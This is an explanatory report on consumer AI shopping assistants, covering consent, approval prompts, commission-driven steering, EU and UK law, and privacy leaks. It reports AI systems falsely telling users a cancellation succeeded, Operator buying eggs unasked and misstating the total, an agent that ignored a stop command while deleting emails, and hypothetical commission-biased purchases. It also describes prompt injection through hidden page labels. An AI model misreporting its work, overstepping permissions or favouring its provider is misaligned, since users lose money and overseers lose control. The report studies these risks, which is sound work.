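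Platforms made the assistant's behavior worse, mainly by asking for data. The assistant sent an unneeded detail in 2.4% of bookings, but in 58% when the form had two extra fields marked "recommended" that weren't necessary. When a review asked AI assistants for personal details, at least one of those details reached the seller in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review. A sponsored label raised purchases of a more expensive option only from 11% to 12%, and a countdown raised them to 14%. Liu's simulated user had asked for the cheapest option that met their requirements, which may have made the label and the countdown easy to ignore.

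Another 288 scenarios involved cancelling a subscription. In some, the platform obstructed the cancellation with discounts, a pause option and a survey. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no model accepted one in any of 1,343 attempts. When the user had not, the assistant accepted a discount or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and nearly all of those 168 came from three models.

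Across the obstructed scenarios, 440 attempts failed to cancel the subscription, and in 184 of these the assistant told the user that it had succeeded. The smallest model made 108 of the false reports, so the problem may be much rarer in better models. Any false report is serious, though, because a user who believes it has no reason to check and will keep paying.

### The $31 eggs

In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without permission from its user, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have ...". He logged in to grocery delivery services to give it access, without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could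 add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer.

OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking its user to confirm, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before any purchase. The user found out from a credit card app alert. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service charges, a tip, a priority fee and a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

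Under the asking rule, Operator clearly should have asked before buying, because Fowler had requested a search and there was little reason to think a purchase would be welcome. Even with a 90% chance that it was, the expected loss from buying without asking would have been about $3, more than the $2 cost assumed above for a question. The safeguard failed because it relied on the model to detect that it was about to buy something and stop. Once Fowler had logged in, Operator could charge the saved card without further approval.

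### General and specific consent

Fowler had consented to a search, to the use of several accounts and to filling a basket on one site, but not to a purchase. A model could easily mistake those permissions for consent to buy. Consent can also be general or specific. Ana might tell her assistant to take care of the weekend, or she might approve a particular non-refundable room at $289 a night. General consent saves her time, but she gives it before she knows what it will cover.

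Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out a strict way to interpret general requests. In auto mode, a separate model checks the actions of Claude Code, an assistant for programmers. This model treats anything the assistant decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job", for example, the assistant may not delete the job with the most similar name. The same standard would stop a booking assistant from cancelling the wrong hotel because it guessed which one the user meant.

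This is hard to apply. The checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. Sometimes this was the user's earlier approval of a similar action, but as Anthropic puts it, "one approval isn't a pattern". "Always allow" buttons turn a single approval into a general one, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that they silently widen what the software may do.

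Users could instead write general rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases that an AI model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money.

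The group that wrote its own rules stopped about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They approved a $25 airport lounge pass 61% of the time, compared with 32% in the group that decided everything. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, and nobody was spending real money. But the result suggests that most people prefer to postpone these decisions, so the protection depends on what happens when the assistant asks.

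### Approval without attention

A click on "approve" is weak evidence of consent if the person does not know what they are approving. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins et al., 2026) argues that human oversight is effective only if the person has the power and authority to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, and procedures to follow. Many approval prompts let the user stop an action but don't give them enough information to understand it.

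*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how an approval request can hide a problem. A user tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals, but the assistant builds a file from the full invoices and asks for approval to send it. The auditor is the right recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the user can't see from the prompt that anything is wrong. Similarly, Ana would not know from "Confirm room, $289" that the assistant had switched to a non-refundable rate after she said her dates might change.

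In the experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The amount of information made a large difference:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
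| The same facts, with the overall effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Hossain and colleagues recommend repeating the user's original instruction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect and linking to the evidence. This design's advantage over the full log could be due to chance. The case for giving people more information is stronger, although it made them slower to decide and slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

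The information in an approval prompt helps only users who read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the product's permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe actions, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a more direct test, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

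Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with its automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own money. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let the software approve everything automatically, and in 31, prompts did not explain what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

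Inattention changes the asking rule. Suppose a user approves a fraction e of the bookings they would refuse if they were paying attention. A question then prevents only part of the expected loss, and asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)(1 − e)L > c

Asking Ana before booking the non-refundable room prevents $6 of expected loss if she reads the question carefully. If she wrongly approves 55% of bad bookings, the error rate of Hossain's volunteers with the shortest prompt, asking prevents $2.70. If she approves 86.4%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, it prevents about $0.82, which is less than the $2 cost of interrupting her. Neither experiment involved hotels, so these figures are only illustrative, and they ignore good bookings that she might refuse by mistake. Each unnecessary question also makes later ones less useful, because Ana becomes less likely to read them.

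One remedy is to ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they look at plans more carefully. Ana could approve the hotel, dates, total price, cancellation terms and restaurant together. Her approval would cover only the plan she saw, so the assistant would have to ask again if the price rose or the refundable rate disappeared.

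Automated checks are another remedy, and in late October 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps. A checker can stop many harmful actions without tiring, but it cannot consent for Ana. If a booking is harmless but she never agreed to it, a checker designed to prevent harm may let it through.

### Changing one's mind during a task

Users must also be able to withdraw consent while the assistant works. Horvitz's basic design principles include an efficient way to stop an automated service, but a stop command is useful only if the software responds to it. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and did not stop when told to.

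More often, the user changes part of the request. When users in *SovereignPA-Bench* added a requirement after the assistant's first action, the models booked the right option in 53.8% of cases. Overall success was 10 percentage points higher than in the control, but only because the new requirement ruled out most of the tempting alternatives. The models also asked more unnecessary questions and ran out of steps more often.

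A refusal can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies permission, which is often what the user wants but feels like overreach if the user objected to the goal itself. If Ana turns down a non-refundable room, she may want a refundable one, or she may have begun to doubt the whole trip. The assistant should find out which before it tries another hotel.

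Once the assistant has booked a hotel room, Ana can cancel only on the hotel's terms, so checking with her matters most just before it books. European proposals include an objection model, in which the assistant might announce that it will book at six o'clock unless she objects, and a confirmation model, in which she must first say yes. The objection model saves her a reply, but her silence may only mean that she was on a plane. That risk may be acceptable for a restaurant table she can cancel for free, but a non-refundable room calls for a clear yes.

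## How sellers and providers can steer an assistant

Ana may clearly approve a hotel room and still have been steered to it. She sees only one or a few of the dozens of rooms the assistant has looked at, and several businesses care which ones she sees. Steering means moving the assistant's choice toward the interest of a seller, a platform or the provider. Sellers and platforms can do this through the pages the assistant reads. The provider can do it when it chooses the model, writes the standing instructions and decides which search results the model receives. A provider has a commercial reason to resist steering by sellers, because users may abandon an assistant that is easily fooled, but it has much less reason to protect users from its own steering.

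### What sellers can change on the page

Much of what advertisers know about catching a person's eye doesn't work on software. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) tested what does. The researchers built a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website with banners, videos and subscription offers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each carried out ten tasks ten times. These models worked from the page's code, in which buttons, links and pictures may carry text descriptions. The researchers also tested OpenAI's Operator, which worked from images of the page.

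In 120 runs of tasks that could lead to a subscription, the three models clicked an "Order Now" strip at the bottom of the screen 79 times and the "Subscribe" link at the top 40 times. In the remaining run, Gemini entered the address of the subscription page directly. No model clicked the banners at the sides, which were pictures with a link attached. When the researchers laid a proper button over each banner, the models used only the left one. They also never scrolled beyond the second screen.

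Nitu and colleagues call this satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough instead of comparing them all. It did no harm when several links led to the same subscription page, but it could cost Ana money. Suppose three hotels meet her requirements, at $240, $265 and $289 a night. If her assistant compares all three, she pays $240. If it takes the first acceptable hotel, she pays about $265 on average when the order is random, and $289 when the most expensive hotel has bought the top position. A precise goal, such as the one Liu's simulated user gave, probably leaves much less room for steering than "under $300" does.

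The paper advises advertisers to place ads at the top left, add real buttons and write off-screen text labels that software can read but people cannot see. Such labels can be honest. Blind people's screen readers rely on similar descriptions, and a clearly marked cancellation deadline would help Ana's assistant. In an earlier test on a travel-booking site, the same researchers found that models tended to choose offers with clearly marked facts, such as price and location, over offers with visual or emotional appeal.

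But an off-screen label lets a hotel make claims to the assistant that no human visitor would notice. If the label contains a command and the assistant obeys it, the assistant has treated data as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A flattering description is harder to guard against, because the assistant has to read descriptions to do its job.

Sellers can also steer an assistant with a truthful offer. One of the ten tasks was to find and enter a competition on the newspaper's site. When entry required a purchase, GPT-4o and Claude bought a subscription in every trial, and Gemini did so in 70%. Operator refused to enter competitions. The researchers had given the models invented card details to use "if you need it", because the models had often refused to continue without payment data. A model could reasonably take that as permission to pay, so the result is better evidence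 that the models judge value poorly than that they exceed their permissions. A hotel could exploit the same weakness by offering a prize draw to guests who book the more expensive room.

The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and newer models would not necessarily resist such offers better. A more capable model is better at recognising that a subscription costs more than a chance of a prize is worth, but it is also better at finding the competition, filling in the form and paying. A weak model may avoid a bad purchase simply by getting stuck. An experiment that counts completed purchases can therefore make capable models look easier to manipulate, while one that presents every model directly with the same choice may show the opposite. Gemini's 70% is hard to interpret because failed attempts and sensible refusals both lower the figure.

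### How providers earn money

Assistants are expensive to run, and their providers can cover the cost with subscriptions, advertising or a share of each sale. OpenAI offers dots through its paid plans. Meta has said that a share of sales will fund Muse.

With a subscription, the provider earns the same amount whichever hotel Ana chooses. But each search uses computing power that the fee has to cover, so the provider saves money if the assistant stops at the first acceptable room. Advertising gives the provider a reason to show Ana the hotels that advertise. A share of each sale gives it a reason to prefer the hotels that pay it the most, and to make sure that she books something. Under the asking rule, an assistant should drop an idea that Ana is unlikely to want, but a provider that earns only from completed sales has a reason to make it keep trying.

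*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the assistant's provider has a deal with the seller charging that price.

None of the safeguards discussed so far would reliably catch this. The purchase is within the user's spending cap and matches their preferences. An approval prompt would show the item and price accurately, and the user would probably approve the purchase, not knowing that the cheaper offer existed.

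A simple calculation shows how strong the provider's influence has to be. Suppose the assistant treats each dollar the provider earns as being worth w dollars of the user's money. If two offers are for the same item, it picks the more expensive one when

w × (difference in commission) > difference in price

Say the seller charging $450 pays an 8% commission, or $36, and the other seller pays nothing. The assistant picks the $450 offer if w is above 25/36, or about 0.69, which would be a strong bias. But if the cheaper offer were $449, a w of 0.03 would be enough. A slight bias therefore has most of its effect on close decisions. In such cases, each user loses about a dollar and has little reason to complain, while the provider earns $36 every time.

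If both sellers paid 8%, the commissions would be $36 and $34, and the assistant would choose the $450 offer only if w were above 12.5. The conflict comes mostly from sellers paying different rates. A provider that accepted only a uniform rate would have little reason to favour one seller over another, although it would still earn more if the user bought something.

The provider could steer the assistant toward its partners without writing w into the software. It could list partners first in the search results it passes to the model, or train the model on a measure of success that includes revenue. Either could produce the same choices, and the model might have no information about the provider's deals with partners to report to the user.

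### The duty of loyalty

A human agent who bought at $450 for this reason would breach the duty of loyalty, the legal duty to put the interests of the person they act for before their own. Riedl and Desai illustrate the duty in American law with an agent whose client sends them to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the client $10,000 and keep the difference, because everything they do in that role must be for the client's benefit.

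A loyal assistant need not always buy the cheapest option. In another of their examples, an agent has up to $100 to send a document that must arrive by 10 a.m., and can choose between a $95 courier and a $75 one. The agent may reasonably choose the $95 courier if the cheaper one has been unreliable lately. The $450 purchase is disloyal because the assistant made it for the provider's benefit. It would have been fine if that seller had offered, say, a better warranty.

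Riedl and Desai argue that the usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness do not cover this. The assistant in their example found the item within budget, and it need not have lied or done anything dangerous. They want developers to make loyalty part of what honesty and harmlessness mean for a shopping assistant. They also point out that courts can penalise a disloyal human agent but not software. A legal duty would therefore have to fall on the provider.

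It is unclear how far such a duty already exists. *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, an article by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, describes different ways to set up an assistant. If an organisation runs the assistant under its own identity, with specific permissions from the user, the organisation is legally the user's agent and may owe them a duty of reasonable care. If the assistant uses the user's own login, responsibility for its mistakes may be unclear. A dot that signs in with Ana's saved login is closer to the second arrangement.

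Consumer Reports proposes that providers accept a duty of loyalty, starting with their terms of service, and build it into the assistant's design. The organisation is exploring such assistants itself, so it has a stake in the idea. A voluntary promise would bind only the providers willing to make it. In June 2026, the American senator Mark Warner presented a draft bill that would apply more widely. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Warner wants a federal registry of trusted assistants and wants assistants to operate like fiduciaries, the legal term for people, such as trustees, who must put someone else's interests first.

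A fiduciary duty of loyalty need not ban commissions. Agency law generally allows a person to accept a conflict of interest once they have been told about it, and a provider could also pass the commission on to the user. A ban might leave many people with a worse assistant or none, because commissions can fund free assistants and fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users have a paid plan. Even a free assistant may cost its users money, though, since sellers may raise their prices to cover the commissions.

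The duty would also be easier to follow if it required only that the provider's earnings not influence the choice. A court could hardly decide whether Ana's interests favoured the quiet room or the cheap one, when Ana might not know herself. The narrower duty would avoid most of this difficulty, because an assistant that misjudged her taste would be making a mistake without being disloyal. Some generality is still useful because, as Riedl and Desai explain, the law imposes loyalty on human agents partly because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should and should not do.

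Enforcement is a more serious problem. A user who never learns of the $425 offer cannot complain, and few who did learn of it would sue over $25. Choosing the more expensive option also does not prove disloyalty, as the courier example shows. But software is in one respect easier to investigate than a person, because a regulator could give the assistant the same request hundreds of times, with and without the commission, and compare what it buys. Liu measured the effect of sponsored labels in a similar way. If the items were identical, the provider would struggle to find an innocent explanation for a consistent difference. The regulator would need access to the provider's systems and contracts, and would have to repeat the test whenever either changed.

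### Disclosure in Britain and the European proposal

British consumer law already covers part of the problem. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. Under this guidance for businesses, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

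One of the guidance's examples is a service whose AI agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching offers. The results should be accurate, and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. A service that presented the $450 offer as the cheapest would clearly fail this standard. An assistant that had only promised to find the item for less than $500 might meet it by disclosing the deal. Disclosure differs from loyalty mainly in that a provider that only has to disclose its partners can go on favouring them. The service in the example also only makes a recommendation, which the customer can compare with other offers, whereas a personal assistant may go on to buy.

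The European Union is considering a rule written for software that buys. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reports that the legal scholar Christoph Busch warned in August 2025 that the EU's planned consumer reform paid too little attention to such software. The European Commission proposed the reform on 11 November 2026 as the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the existing directive on unfair commercial practices and the 27 sets of national rules based on it.

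The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could then impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

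Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer without human intervention. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, consumers would have to choose one of three settings when they first use an assistant: confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set (such as a maximum price), or none. They could change the setting at any time. Before they confirmed a contract, the assistant would have to show them the key information about it.

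If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the assistant must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if they have switched confirmation off. The assistant in Riedl and Desai's example could therefore not have bought the item at $450 on its own. Lawyers at William Fry describe this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. The rule gives providers a reason to charge subscriptions instead of taking commissions, because an assistant funded by subscriptions could buy without stopping to ask each time.

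The exception would cover any payment, even a uniform commission, which creates little reason to favour one seller. But it is much easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, because a regulator would only have to show that the seller paid and the assistant did not ask, not that the money changed the choice.

The weakness of this protection is that it depends on the consumer's answer. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal as a whole for expecting people to protect themselves, and fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate. The piece leaves the rules on AI agents for separate analysis, but its criticism applies to them too. If most sellers pay a commission, an assistant funded this way will ask its users about most purchases, and they may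 get used to approving them.

The wording of the request would matter a great deal, since volunteers in Hossain's study approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt stated the overall effect. "We may earn a commission" is unlikely to make anyone reconsider, whereas "The same item costs $425 from a seller that does not pay us" gives the user a reason to refuse. The assistant can only write the second version if it has kept a record of the offers it rejected.

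The proposal also has gaps. Article 26 does not apply to financial services, which EU consumer law normally takes to include insurance. Insurance is in the group of purchases that people in Accenture's poll were most willing to leave entirely to an assistant, and users may struggle to tell whether a recommended policy is bad. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the level of protection for people who use AI agents still needs careful study.

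It is also unclear how far the proposal would stop sellers from steering assistants. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. An off-screen label that misleads Ana's assistant does not deceive Ana directly, because she never sees it. A regulator could argue that the label still distorts her economic behaviour, since the assistant is buying on her behalf. That seems the better reading, but the proposal's list of banned designs includes tricks aimed at people, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make someone reverse a decision. The Commission would have the power to extend the list to misleading text that only software can read.

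## Personal data and whose consent is needed

An assistant can harm its user by telling a seller too much, even if nobody has steered it. To plan Ana's weekend, her assistant reads her calendar, the email thread with her three friends, receipts from past trips and the notes in its memory. The hotel needs only her name, the dates, a way to contact her and a payment. The restaurant needs a name, a time and the number of guests. If Ana has coeliac disease, the restaurant also needs to know that one guest must avoid gluten.

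The provider receives far more personal data than the hotel or the restaurant. The model normally runs on the provider's computers, so any email the assistant opens is sent there. After the trip, some of this data remains in the assistant's memory, in its log, and in the records of the hotel and the restaurant. Ana saw the price of the room before she approved the booking, but nobody showed her a list of what the assistant had read to find the room.

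### When sharing is appropriate

Ana wants the restaurant to know about her diet but may not want her employer to, so labelling each fact as private or public would not help the assistant much. The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, handles such cases. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle. According to *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), users who delegate shopping assume a transmission principle under which the assistant passes on only what the task requires.

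When Ana's assistant tells the restaurant about her diet, the kitchen can cook safely for her, which is why she mentioned it. If the assistant then books a flight with a meal, asking for a gluten-free one follows much the same norm. If the flight has no food, the airline has no use for the information. Neither business needs the name of her illness, since "gluten-free" is enough. If the airline passed her request on to a travel insurer, it would violate the norm, even though it had obtained the information properly.

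The theory is harder to apply where norms are still forming. People know what to expect of a waiter or a doctor, but few have settled expectations of software that reads a year of email to book a dinner. Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default but allows a new practice to replace them if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Norms also differ between cultures and individuals, as *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) acknowledges. Language models do not reliably follow even clear norms. In the simulated conversations in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), models shared information with people who were entitled to it, but also with people who were not.

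### How much assistants disclose

Researchers measure needless disclosure by giving an assistant a task and personal information, only part of which the task requires. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) contains 246 such tasks for working copies of a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and an online shop. One task includes a couple's chat about both the television they want on their wish list and the prescriptions they have to collect. A second AI model checked each of the assistant's actions for details it should have left out.

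Without special instructions, the assistants leaked such details in 10% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 46% (GPT-4o mini) of tasks. Leaks were much more common in tasks that required more writing. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post and 22 of the 42 that involved a contact form, but only 1 of the 26 that involved a wish list. When booking a hotel, an assistant is therefore probably more likely to leak such details in the "special requests" box than in the date menu.

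Goel and Gurevych tested 15 newer models on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. Each scenario lists what the assistant's message must contain and what it must leave out. On average, the models leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios. Four of them show how much the results varied:

| Model | Included everything required | Leaked something | Refused | Leaked when it did not refuse |
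|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The model that performed best on the tasks also leaked the most personal data, and GPT-5.4's figure was low partly because of refusals. A provider that tests only whether its assistant finishes the job would learn little about how much it leaks. The percentages do not estimate how often assistants leak data in ordinary use, because a search program generated the scenarios and kept those in which trial models both finished the task and disclosed too much.

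People can also disagree about what counts as a leak. In a more realistic run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, "a quick message with the remaining" items. The model sent her all twelve, including reminders about the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. A human assistant in a hurry might have done the same, but a short question would have settled what the user meant.

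Assistants also disclose information through what they click. An assistant that clicks on a product labelled "Divorce Party" tells the shop as much as one that types "divorced" into the search box. Roh and colleagues ran 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites, using three older OpenAI models and two programs for controlling a browser, for a total of 1,080 runs. On Amazon, GPT-4o with one of the programs openly revealed irrelevant details 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typed text. On eBay, the same combination did so 28 times through navigation and 58 times through text, so the ratio depends on the site. The counts include trivial details, such as a preference for Bluetooth, but a safeguard that checks only what the assistant types would still miss many disclosures.

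Instructions can help if they are specific. When Roh and colleagues told GPT-4o to be careful not to use irrelevant information, its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0% in a small trial with 13 invented users. Goel and Gurevych had three models first name the recipient and state what was appropriate to tell that person. Leakage among the tasks the models attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages containing all the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but only Goel and Gurevych's instruction gave the models a standard for deciding what to share.

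Privacy and usefulness often went together in these experiments. In Roh and colleagues' tests, removing irrelevant details before the assistant started raised completion rates by up to 17.9 percentage points and never lowered them by more than 3.3. Filtering at the end worked badly in Goel and Gurevych's tests, where a separate model that wasn't given the task censored each finished message. It removed so much that the share of messages containing all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

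Two problems remain even for a discreet assistant. Websites may request more information than they need, and Liu found that two unnecessary form fields were enough to make most assistants' bookings disclose too much. *GapLeak* (2026) also points out that telling an assistant which sources it may use does not block its access to the others.

### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's version of it require a legal basis for any use of personal data. One basis is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The organisation must be able to prove that the person consented. Another basis is that the organisation needs the data to perform a contract with the person, so the hotel can record Ana's name and dates for the booking she asked for without a separate consent.

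The rules are stricter for "special category" data, which includes information about health and religion. An organisation needs explicit consent to use it, with a few exceptions. A diagnosis of coeliac disease is health data, and a request for a kosher or halal meal may reveal a person's religion. The instruction "Take care of the weekend" is too general to count as explicit consent to share either.

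Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions. The hotel is the controller of its own guest records. The controller is harder to identify for data the assistant handles. Ana chose the goal, but the provider decided how the software searches her email, what it stores and for how long. There is therefore a strong case for treating the provider as the controller of the assistant's memory and logs, and of any data the provider uses for training. The provider could more plausibly call itself a processor when the assistant only fills in a form as Ana asked.

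Other companies may supply the model, the browser or a connection to a booking site. Wired-Gov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* explains that this makes controllers and processors harder to tell apart. Jenkins and colleagues argue that such systems don't need an entirely new kind of accountability. However, existing laws assign duties to roles that don't match how these companies divide the work.

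Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, addressed such systems several times in 2026. Its first report, published on 8 January according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), warned of purposes so broad that they could cover almost anything, software that uses more data than a task needs, and personal assistants that gather a lot of information in one place. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers, stresses that the report is not formal guidance, but summarises some of its useful advice. Companies should define a purpose for each stage of the work, let users choose which databases the assistant can access, and not collect data just because it might be useful one day. Explicit consent to the use of health data may be invalid unless people have a genuine choice, for example because they can use the assistant without it. The regulator also doubts that users can always keep the software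 under control, which puts more of the burden on suppliers.

In October, the regulator's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on advertising, concludes that AI agents create no new data protection requirements in advertising and that a company cannot transfer its responsibility to an agent. Who counts as the controller is still undecided. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that this question was among the topics of a consultation that will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

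Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its wording could cover a non-refundable booking, which has a legal effect because Ana then owes the hotel money. But the article mainly protects people from organisations that use software to judge them, such as a bank that refuses a loan, whereas Ana's assistant is carrying out her own request. It also permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person or that have their explicit consent, provided the person can obtain human review. The article will probably matter more when a landlord's software rejects an application that Ana's assistant has sent.

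If Ana confirms the booking, the software has formally not decided alone. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A provider could face a similar argument if its users approve nearly everything they see. Britain has since relaxed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make most such decisions automatically if they inform people, let them contest the outcome and offer human intervention. The limits are tighter for special category data.

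### The friends in the email thread

Ana can consent to a provider processing her own messages, but the thread also contains messages from her friends. One of them, Marta, has written that she is pregnant and will not be drinking. She told her friends this, and none of them can consent on her behalf to a company processing it. Marta may not know that Ana has an assistant, and the only sure way to keep her messages from it would be to stop writing to Ana.

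The GDPR does not apply to what people do with data in purely personal or household activities. Its preamble mentions correspondence and keeping addresses, so Ana can read Marta's email and save her address without falling under the regulation. The Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly. It denied the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church worker who described her colleagues on a public web page, and to František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. Ana could lose the exemption too if she had her assistant post the friends' plans publicly. Telling one restaurant about one guest's diet is much closer to ordinary private life.

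Ana's exemption does not cover the provider. According to the same preamble, the regulation applies to companies that supply the means for household activities. A provider acting as controller therefore needs its own legal basis for using Marta's data. It could claim a legitimate interest, which it has to weigh against Marta's interests and rights. That is a reasonable basis for finding out which weekend she is free, but it is not enough for using the fact that she is pregnant, which is health data and normally requires her explicit consent.

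Taken strictly, this would make it nearly impossible for an assistant to read anybody's email, because people often mention each other's illnesses. Email services have stored such messages for decades without asking every sender. But an assistant can also turn Marta's remark into a note, "Marta is pregnant", and use it months later in an unrelated task. The legal position would be much easier to defend if the assistant took only what it needed from the thread and kept no lasting notes about the friends.

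Contextual integrity leads to a similar answer. Marta would hardly object if Ana asked the restaurant to avoid unpasteurised cheese for one guest, or if Ana's partner looked through the thread for a free weekend. But when she told Ana about the pregnancy, she did not intend for a company to keep a record of it. The assistant can make the request to the restaurant without naming Marta, and it can book the hotel in Ana's name alone if the hotel allows that. Using only Ana's name is also simpler for the hotel. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that businesses must give people certain information when they obtain data about them indirectly, which would include names that a hotel gets from somebody else's assistant.

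In one of Goel and Gurevych's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included confidential personnel information about three members of the user's team in an update to a colleague. Asking the user to approve the message might have prevented this, but only if the user thought about the three team members.

### Consent given by software

While booking the hotel, Ana's assistant will encounter cookie banners and privacy notices that ask for consent. Roh and colleagues cite research showing that software for controlling browsers may disable or misconfigure privacy protections, including the default responses to cookie banners. The assistant may therefore accept tracking on Ana's behalf even though nobody decided that it should.

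In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes software that handles consent requests. The user first answers a few questions about their attitude to privacy and how much they know about it. The software then reads each site's policy, decides routine cases from this profile and refers unclear or risky ones to the user. It records its reasons so that the user can check and reverse its decisions, and it suggests another site if even the minimum consent would be too risky. Freiberger argues that such software should support the user's decision, not act as a legal proxy, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and freely given. A profile written in advance can hardly express a specific choice about a company the user has not yet encountered.

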